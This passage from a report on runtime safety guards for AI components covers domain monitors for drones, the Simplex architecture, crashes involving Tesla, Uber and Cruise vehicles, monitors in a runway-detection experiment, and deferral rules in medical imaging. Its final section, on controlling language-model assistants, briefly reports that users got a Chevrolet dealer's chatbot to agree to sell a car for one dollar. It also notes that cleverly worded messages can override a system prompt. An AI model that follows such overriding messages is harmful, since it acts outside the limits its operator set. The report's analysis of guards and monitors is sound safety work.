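Torens and colleagues ran the monitor on logs from real drone flights, where it flagged a breach of the altitude limit. They also built a monitor for a component that detects other aircraft, and tested it on a simulated Boeing 737 that they deliberately steered outside the component's domain. These tests confirm that the triggers fire when a recorded number crosses a limit, but not that 20 metres is the right limit. The drone logs were also processed after the flights, not during them.

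No single sensor measures conditions such as "cloudy" or "urban" the way an altimeter measures height. Other researchers have proposed rules that define such conditions from measurements, for instance light rain from droplet size and rate of rainfall. Torens and colleagues suggest taking weather information from outside sources when the aircraft cannot measure it. They conclude that the component cannot safely run if the necessary sensor is missing or has failed, because nobody can then establish that the aircraft is inside the domain. A monitor should therefore treat the aircraft as outside the domain whenever it cannot confirm otherwise.

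### Choosing among components with overlapping domains

An aircraft may carry several components that do the same job under different conditions. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, describes how a system can choose between them. In its simplest example, an aircraft has a lidar altimeter, which measures distance with a laser and works from the ground up to 30 metres, and a GPS altimeter, which works from 15 to 1,000 metres. Running both all the time would drain the battery.

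The selector lists every state the aircraft could reach in the next step and makes sure that at least one running component will be valid in each. If altitude can change by at most five metres per step, the choices are as follows.

| Altitude now | Possible next altitudes | Cautious rule runs | Economical rule runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5, 10, 15 m | Lidar and GPS | Lidar |
| 25 m | 20, 25, 30 m | Lidar and GPS | Lidar |
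| 30 m | 25, 30, 35 m | Lidar and GPS | GPS |
| 35 m | 30, 35, 40 m | Lidar and GPS | GPS |

The cautious rule runs every component that might be valid at the next step, while the economical rule runs the smallest set that includes a valid component for every condition that might occur then. At 30 metres the economical rule runs GPS, because the lidar would fail if the aircraft climbed to 35 metres.

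They apply the method to two AI components that look for people on the ground, one for altitudes up to 20 metres and the other for 20 to 50. These domains meet only at 20 metres. An aircraft at that height could next be at 15 or 25 metres, so even the rule that saves computation requires running both components, and a small drone may not have the computing power for that. If the low-altitude component's domain reached 25 metres, one component would always be enough.

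The main advantage of this design is that it makes certification easier. A new component for higher altitudes can be certified on its own limited domain without retraining the others, and the selector is a small lookup table that conventional methods can verify. But the researchers have not yet tested the design in flight, and they assume that components start and stop instantly. The economical rule also has no hysteresis, so a drone moving up and down between 25 and 30 metres would keep switching altimeters.

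The altitude table also leaves out the other limits. In the example, the GPS altimeter is valid only up to 10 metres per second, so an air taxi flying faster than that above 30 metres would have no valid altimeter. The numbers are illustrative, but a real selector would have to check all the parameters together.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In these examples, the guard chooses between components of similar complexity. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still rescue the system after the complex controller's next action, and switches to the simple controller before rescue becomes impossible. It does not judge how well the complex controller is performing.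 Sha's standard example was the Boeing 777, whose new flight control software had a backup derived from the older 747.

Suppose a shuttle bus is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its simple controller can only brake, at 4 m/s², so the bus needs 50 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 4)). The decision module runs ten times a second, and the complex controller could at worst accelerate at 2 m/s² between two checks. The bus would then have moved about 2 metres and would need 51 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller at about 53 metres, or earlier if the brakes take time to respond. With hysteresis, it might return control to the complex controller only when the gap exceeds the stopping distance by 10 metres.

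This gives strong assurance about a complex controller that nobody understands, as long as the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. The distance may be wrong if the module and the controller rely on the same perception software.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no full solution to this for cars. A conventional emergency braking system is simple enough to verify, but it intervenes abruptly and covers only some hazards. In tests they cite, such systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They propose layers like those in a nuclear power station, which has a normal control system, a limitation system that intervenes earlier and more gently, and a shutdown system verified to the highest standard. In a car, a separate AI safety system could be the middle layer, so that emergency braking would rarely be needed. Another option is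 to give the vehicle a simpler task. For example, a shuttle on a dedicated track does not need AI to recognise pedestrians, so a conventional guard may be enough.

### When the fallback is a person

Regulation 157 gives a driver ten seconds to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found a mean take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. But averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20, so ten seconds may not always be enough. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent.

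Averages hide the slow drivers, who matter most here. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control with no emergency ahead, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Steering steadily again can take longer, and drivers in an earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed around 35 to 40 seconds.

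Ten seconds is a comfortable time for a typical driver to take over but too short for some, which is why the regulation adds an automatic stop. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants expect something to happen and nobody can get hurt. A real driver who has used the system for months without a request to take over may respond more slowly.

The crash at Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 shows what can happen when nothing keeps a system within the conditions it was designed for. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, failed to brake for a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature on highways with limited access. This road had side roads and crossing traffic, but the car still let him switch the feature on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)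 found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers but also blamed the design, which "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation" (quoted by Dobbe) and let him use the system in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance. They found that the system could not have recognised the lorry and was never designed to. Dobbe infers two possible remedies: making the vision system detect such lorries, or restricting it to places where its errors cannot create a hazard. In this report's terms, Tesla had described a domain in the manual, but the guard did not enforce it.

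In September 2016 Tesla released an update that locked drivers out of the steering feature for the rest of a drive if they ignored repeated warnings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later that year the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. In March 2019 a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, died in a similar crash, again with Autopilot on and a lorry crossing the highway.

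In December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The recall was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks for drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but drivers could still switch the feature on there. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after identifying 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued. NHTSA later opened two investigations into Tesla's more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" feature, one in October 2024 over crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, and one in October 2025 over violations of traffic law.

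A guard that is too strict also leads to deaths if the component drives better than people. Tesla argued in 2023 that it had a moral duty to make its systems widely available, because its data showed that they saved lives. But its published figures compared Autopilot, which people use mostly on highways, with driving on all roads, where crashes are more frequent per mile. The figures therefore could not show that Autopilot was safer on a road like the one at Williston.

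On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a trained operator whose only job was to take over if the software failed. The radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount from the investigators' report, the software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again, and so on, settling on a bicycle only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because the classification kept changing, the software never worked out where she was going.

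The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19 metres per second) and was about 50 metres from her when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 46 metres, so a guard that reacted to any object moving into the car's path, whatever its type, might have saved her.

Uber had removed several protections that could have helped. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. To prevent false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay between detecting a hazard and acting on it, which used up nearly all of the last 1.2 seconds. According to the NTSB, the operator had been watching a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car had no real-time check that the operator was watching the road, which Regulation 157 requires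 even for an ordinary driver. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

### When the safe stop does the harm

Cars without anyone at the wheel need an automatic fallback, which can also fail. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began its fallback for a minor collision, which was to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

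Pulling over is usually the right thing to do, because a car that stops where it is can get in the way. San Francisco had reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services. But the pull-over manoeuvre relied on the unwritten condition that nobody was under the car, and nothing checked this. A fallback needs defined conditions of use as much as the component does. After a collision whose nature is uncertain, the safer default is probably to stay still and call for a person.

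Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that Cruise's poor initial response probably made the regulators' reaction more severe. Cruise played the video to regulators in meetings the day after the crash, but its staff did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. Its first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

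### Failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent

The probability that a component fails dangerously and its guard misses the failure is the component's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the guard misses. This share may be far higher than the guard's overall failure rate. For example, if the component and the guard each fail in one of every 10,000 demands, they may fail together much more often than once in 100 million demands, the figure obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby call the argument for that figure naive.

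| Share of the component's failures that the guard misses | Combined failure rate | With a million demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent failures) | 1 in 100 million | One failure every 100 days |
| 1% | 1 in a million | One a day |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 25% | 1 in 40,000 | 25 a day |
| 100% (identical failures) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |

The share can be high even when separate teams build the component and the guard without communicating, because the same situations can be difficult for both. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is hard, such as a pedestrian lying under a car, and each device fails in half of the hard situations. In ordinary situations, each fails once in 20,000. Each device then has an overall failure rate of one in 10,000. But both fail together in a quarter of the hard situations, or once in 40,000 situations overall, which is 2,500 times as often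 as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. AI components may well fail together even more often, because they often learn from similar data. Dai and colleagues consider it a weak safeguard in hospitals to have one AI model check another, since the second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots and does not encode the hospital's constraints.

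Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components, such as a different kind of guard, are generally more reliable, but they know of no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent. Engineers can instead measure the share in the table directly, by collecting the component's known failures and replaying them to the guard. If the guard catches all of 300 such failures, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures of that kind. In the example above, this would support a combined rate of one in a million.

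Supporting a rate of one in 100 million in the same way would take about 30,000 recorded failures. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands would need 300 million demands to produce that many. Even then, the result would cover only failures that resemble the recorded ones, and Cruise probably had no recording of a pedestrian trapped under one of its cars before October 2023.

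## Judging whether the component can handle a given input

A sharp frontal X-ray of an adult meets all three of the invented hospital's conditions, but the reader may still get it wrong. The image might come from a new scanner with slightly different contrast, or show an implant that did not exist when the developers collected their training images. Someone might have tampered with it in ways that a person can't see but that mislead the model. Or the image may be ordinary except for a faint tumour partly hidden behind the heart. It would be hard to write conditions that exclude all these cases, so the guard also has to judge each input individually.

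### Three boundaries and a monitor for each

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three boundaries that different research communities have mostly studied separately. The *domain of use* contains the inputs people have decided to allow. The *training distribution* contains the inputs that resemble the data the model learned from. The *model scope*, or competence, contains the inputs this particular model gets right. The film from the new scanner is inside the domain of use but outside the training distribution. The film with the hidden tumour is inside both but outside the model scope.

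Each boundary needs its own monitor. An *operational design domain (ODD) monitor* checks the written conditions before the model runs.

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor* also runs before the model and checks for inputs unlike the training data. An input may differ in form, as with the new scanner's contrast (a covariate shift), or in content, as with the new implant (a semantic shift). The monitor learns what is usual from the training data instead of following hand-written rules.

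An *out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor* checks for signs that the model is making a mistake. It examines the model's output or internal activity, so the model has to process at least part of the input first. The hospital's confidence threshold is a simple example. Other monitors compare the answers of several models, or check that successive answers are consistent, for instance that a runway doesn't vanish from one video frame and reappear in the next.

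Many researchers also use "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that examine activity inside the model. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use only the input, because unusual activity inside a model could come from a strange input or from a misreading of a normal one. The difference between strange inputs and errors also affects how to test a monitor. Models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, so a monitor that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs may be poor at spotting errors.

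### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared the three monitors on a component that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The images came from LARD, a public dataset made largely with Google Earth. They defined the domain by six parameters of the aircraft's position and attitude, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (at most 10° either way). Only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside this domain. They discarded the rest, fine-tuned a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

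The ODD monitor checked the six parameters. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected any image with an extreme value compared with the training set. The OMS monitor recorded the values in one of the detector's last layers when the detector was right, drew boxes around clusters of those values, and rejected any detection outside the boxes.

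The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed it too inaccurately. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, except in the last column. The last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Images accepted | Error rate on accepted images |
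|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7% |

All three monitors together roughly halved the number of errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. But most of the improvement came from using the detector less often. The monitors rejected about 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have reduced the errors from 20.2% to about 12%. Only the OMS monitor was much better than rejecting images at random. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejected, compared with 22% of those rejected by the ODD monitor and 21% of those rejected by the OOD monitor.

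This comparison is a little unfair because the ODD monitor is meant to keep a component within conditions that people have approved, whether or not it would cope outside them. The monitors were also simple, and the dataset had no weather information to check. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is not ready for safety-critical use because it raises so many false alarms.

The OOD monitor proved more useful when Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor missed 94% of the errors because it relies on the detector's internal values, which the noise had also corrupted. But with a medium level of frosted blur, the detector failed on 38.6% of images and the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of those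 errors, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then using the OMS monitor for finer judgements.

### When to refer a case

Someone has to choose each monitor's threshold, usually by weighing coverage (the share of cases the component handles itself) against selective risk (its error rate on those cases).

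Suppose the hospital's reader would make 50 errors if it handled all 1,000 films, giving it a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 5%. The hospital then adds a guard that refers the 200 films the reader is least confident about to a radiologist, and the reader makes 8 errors on the other 800. Coverage is now 80% and selective risk is 1%. The reader would have made the other 42 errors on the referred films, so its confidence was a good guide to its mistakes.

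The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk for every possible threshold. To draw it, engineers sort the test cases from most to least confident and calculate the error rate on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The curve starts low and rises towards the error rate of the unguarded component if confidence is informative, and is roughly flat if it isn't.

The best point on the curve depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. Suppose one error is as bad as 20 referrals. Without a guard, the 50 errors are as bad as 1,000 referrals. With the guard, the 8 remaining errors are as bad as 160 referrals, and adding the 200 actual referrals makes 360. Referring 200 films at random would leave about 40 errors, for a total of about 1,000, which is no better than having no guard.

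The computer scientist C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave the general rule in a 1970 paper. Let *p* be the probability that the component is wrong about a case, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a referral. Handling the case costs *pE* on average, and referring it costs *R*. The component should therefore refer the case when

*p* > *R* ÷ *E*

In the example, the limit is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The table shows results at other thresholds, using invented figures consistent with the totals above.

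| Films the reader handles | Its errors | Selective risk | Total cost | Total cost if radiologists misread 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most confident | 1 | 0.2% | 520 | 1,020 |
| The 800 most confident | 8 | 1.0% | 360 | 560 |
| The 900 most confident | 17 | 1.9% | 440 | 540 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reader makes 9 errors in the 100 films between the 800th and the 900th. This 9% error rate is above the 5% limit, so the reader should refer those films. It makes 7 errors in the 300 films between the 500th and the 800th, or 2.3%, so it should keep those.

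Chow's rule assumes that a referred case always gets the right answer. If radiologists misread 10 of the 200 referred films, those errors cost another 200 and the total rises from 360 to 560. The best threshold also moves. If *q* is the probability that the radiologist is wrong, a referral costs *R* + *qE*, and the rule becomes

*p* > *R* ÷ *E* + *q*

With *q* at 5% for every film, the limit is 10%. The reader should now keep the films with a 9% error rate, which reduces the total slightly, to 540. But if radiologists make nine of their ten errors on the 100 hardest films, keeping the films with a 9% error rate raises the total to 620, and the original guard is better. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurately its radiologists read the films it plans to refer. Their average accuracy on all films is a poor guide.

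The rule also shows how bad an error must be to justify a given threshold. The hospital clears a film only if the reader is more than 99% confident that it is normal. That threshold is right if missing an abnormality is 100 times as bad as having a radiologist read the film. A manager who lowers the threshold to 97% is treating a miss as only about 33 times as bad.

All of this requires *p* to be an accurate probability. If the reader reports 97% confidence on films where it is right 90% of the time, it will keep films that it should refer. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way. A model that writes free text poses a further problem because it has no short list of possible answers to assign probabilities to.

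### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming that the model's confidence is a real probability. The hospital gathers 999 films that further tests confirmed as abnormal and that the developers did not use in training. The reader gives each film a suspicion score, and the hospital takes the tenth lowest score as its threshold. The reader may clear a new film only if its score is below that threshold.

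Suppose a patient with an abnormality has an X-ray. If the film comes from the same population as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance that the reader wrongly clears the film is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for *n* held-out cases and an error budget ε, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is ε(*n* + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 99 abnormal films and a budget of 1%, *k* is zero and the reader is not allowed to clear any films. Christensen and colleagues used the same procedure to set the threshold of their kernel method.

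The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. A poor reader will give many abnormal films low scores, which pushes the threshold down and leaves few films that it can clear. The method limits errors but does not guarantee coverage.

However, it assumes that old and new films are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption. It also assumes that the diagnoses are correct. If radiologists overlooked some tumours, those films are missing from the 999, and the threshold depends too much on the obvious cases.

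The 1% is also an average over many possible sets of 999 films. With any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is an average over all kinds of abnormality too, so if small tumours make up a twentieth of abnormal films, the reader could miss 10% of them and still meet the 1% budget by missing about 0.5% of the rest.

The hospital's choice of calibration films also matters a lot. Suppose it had used a mixture of normal and abnormal films and allowed an error rate of 1% across all of them. If 5% of the films were abnormal, the reader could miss a fifth of those and stay within the limit.

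### Deferral in breast screening

In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a clinician instead of a diagnostic model. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis. It learns at which scores clinicians were more often right than the model, and refers new cases with those scores to them. It doesn't need the images or any change to the model. On past records from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the test used past cases, it could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the referred ones.

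A Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), has the same limitation. The researchers used half of a set of 41,469 mammograms from Utrecht to set thresholds and the other half for testing. Their model gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

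The model's predictions were certain for 38% of exams. Its AUC was 0.96 on these exams and 0.87 on the others. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than one without, so guessing would score 0.5.) The combined strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, almost the same as two radiologists (6.7 and 23.9). In the test half, the strategy missed only one cancer that screening had found, an early one that one of the two original radiologists had also passed as normal.

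The uncertainty measure clearly helped, but two of the study's findings could be obstacles in practice. The model was uncertain more often about younger women with dense breasts, so they would benefit less from faster reading. And the AI alone would have decided 19% of recalls, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls.

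*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied deferral in live use, with 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. If a radiologist passed an exam that the AI considered highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist and marked the area. Radiologists still read every exam. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

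In this non-randomised study, radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often on exams that the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, and their result held up in several alternative analyses, but statistical adjustment is weaker than randomisation.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. Radiologists found 45 cancers in the tagged exams, or 1.6% of all cancers detected. The calculation cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

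When neither radiologist could see the AI's tags, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 exams tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 20 in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. The cancer counts are small, and the radiologists' choice of exams may explain the gap, but it could also be that a "normal" tag made radiologists less careful.

Better evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted exams for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one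 and include those that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The upper end is just within the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling the AI approach no worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-positive rate was the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

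MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention an exam gets. It is much weaker evidence for removing people entirely, because at least one radiologist read every exam. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader, not as a replacement for radiologists.

The threshold remains a local decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 report on the GEMINI study, modelled several ways of using AI to decide which exams need only one human reader. One would have saved 44% of the reading but missed one cancer that routine reading found, while another would have saved 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too small to show that the second is safer.

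### Deferral in chest X-rays

The evidence on chest X-rays is thinner. Of the eleven studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, only two were prospective. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) describes a more recent randomised trial in England, which tested using AI to decide which films radiologists should read first but did not let the AI clear any.

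Selective risk depends heavily on the patients, as two studies in the review show. One covered 1.3 million films from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, of which 1.5% were abnormal. The other was a prospective study of 20,944 films at a hospital in Singapore, of which 61% were abnormal if non-urgent findings are included. The two readers caught similar shares of the abnormal films (96.2% and 97.6%), but abnormal films made up only 0.08% of those cleared in the Emirates and 5.0% of those cleared in Singapore. If the Singapore hospital had relied on the selective risk measured at the visa centres, it would have underestimated its own by a factor of about 60.

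### The clinicians who get the remaining cases

Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty. In practice, the work per referral depends on the guard, because a good guard leaves people with harder cases. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams that the AI tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. Based on the average times, removing the 59% of exams tagged as normal would have saved only about 46% of the reading time in the AI group.

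Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading mammograms takes up only 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norway's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5%, or about 3.3 person-years a year nationally. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved. They assumed each reading takes a minute but measured an average of 41 seconds, so the real saving may be smaller.

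Disagreements between readers take time too. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of ways to integrate AI, includes a study in which using AI as the second reader halved human readings but increased exams needing arbitration by 305%. With a stricter threshold, the increase was 113%.

Nash and colleagues worry that a list made up mainly of difficult films could tire radiologists and lead to more errors. They also worry that radiologists may lose their sense of what a normal film looks like, and that trainees would have fewer chances to learn it. In the Singapore study, 83% of the films left after the reader had cleared its share were abnormal, up from 61%. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping some normal films in every radiologist's list, which would use up part of the time saved.

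These concerns are plausible, but nobody has yet measured them well. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison had no control group, so something else may explain the drop. The AI in colonoscopy also points out growths while the doctor works, whereas a deferral system takes whole cases away, so the effect on skill may differ. Sánchez also found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer or gave a wrong suggestion, and that doctors trained in AI were still misled. This matters for deferral because a referred case often arrives with the AI's opinion attached.

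### Confidence when the data change

A classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the answers it can give. If an X-ray reader can only answer "normal" or "abnormal" and receives a picture of a knee, it will still split its confidence between the two, and may put 99% on "normal". Its confidence is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the guard most depends on it. The runway detector's OMS monitor failed under noise for a similar reason.

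Smaller changes are harder to notice. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces softer images, and the reader's suspicion score falls slightly for every film. More abnormal films now fall below the conformal threshold, and the reader may miss 5% of all abnormal films while the hospital still believes it misses 1%. The guard also refers fewer films to radiologists, which looks like an improvement.

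According to Sánchez, a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently, and routine use had not revealed the problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found an average AUC of 0.89 across studies, but estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new screening programme. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the variation, so a programme has to test the model on its own patients.

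A software update can have the same effect as a new scanner. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one commercial mammography model. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a guard that refers exams with the top score would now select different exams. The proportion of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%), so an operator could not assume that the new version is better at everything. The guard's threshold needs recalibrating on cases with known diagnoses after each update.

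Such cases take time to collect. The invented hospital did not learn that its reader had missed a tumour until five months after the X-ray, and by then the reader could have cleared thousands of films under the same faulty threshold. Without waiting for diagnoses, the hospital can monitor signals such as the brightness and contrast of incoming films and the distribution of suspicion scores. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to send more films to radiologists until the hospital has recalibrated the guard. But these signals would not reveal a change that leaves the images and scores looking the same, for example if the hospital starts to receive more patients with a disease the reader has always tended to overlook.

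## Keeping language models and agents within their task

A language model will attempt almost any request, unlike the X-ray reader, which can only answer "normal" or "abnormal". In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, got its customer-service chatbot to write computer code and to agree to sell a car for one dollar.

Each company that uses such a model therefore has to define its own domain of use. The insurer with the home-policy assistant might allow questions about cover and claims, in English or French, from customers who have logged in. It might also let the assistant look up a policy but not pay a claim. The model can do far more than this. It could probably translate a poem or solve a physics problem, but the insurer has tested it only on insurance, pays for every answer, and may be liable for any medical or legal advice given under its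 name.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) argue in *OffTopicEval* that assistants should also refuse off-topic requests because one that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, which signals a risk of more serious failures. The argument is plausible but too strong, because a developer may train a model thoroughly to refuse requests for weapons and hardly at all to refuse off-topic physics questions. They also cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, but that question was on topic, so a scope check would have let it through.

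### Five layers of control

| Layer | In the insurer's assistant | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Answer only questions about home insurance" | Inside the model |
| Trained refusal | Declines to explain how to make a weapon | Inside the model |
| Separate classifier | Rejects messages that are not about home insurance | Outside |
| Limits on tools and data | Can read only the logged-in customer's policy | Outside |
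| Approval by a person | A claims handler confirms each payment | Outside |

The *system prompt* is text that the company places before every conversation. It can list allowed and forbidden topics and give a standard reply for everything else. It costs almost nothing, and the insurer can change it in minutes. But the model processes the system prompt and the customer's message together, so a cleverly worded message can override the prompt's instructions.

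In *trained refusal*, the model's developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline and usually also trains it to give the system prompt priority over the user. Every company that uses the model gets the same training, so it covers general harms but not the limits of home insurance.

Both controls depend on the model that writes the answer, so a message that misleads the model about its topic can defeat both. Similarly, heavy noise corrupted both the runway detector and the monitor that relied on the detector's internal values.

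A *separate classifier* is a smaller model that classifies each message before the main model receives it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that checks whether a user's message is relevant to the system prompt, so the same classifier can serve many companies. Its developers had no real conversations before launch, so they used a language model to generate on-topic and off-topic messages for training.

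A classifier's mistakes mostly affect legitimate customers, because they send most of the messages. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 are off topic, and its classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly rejects 3% of the rest. It would block 190 off-topic messages and 294 legitimate ones.

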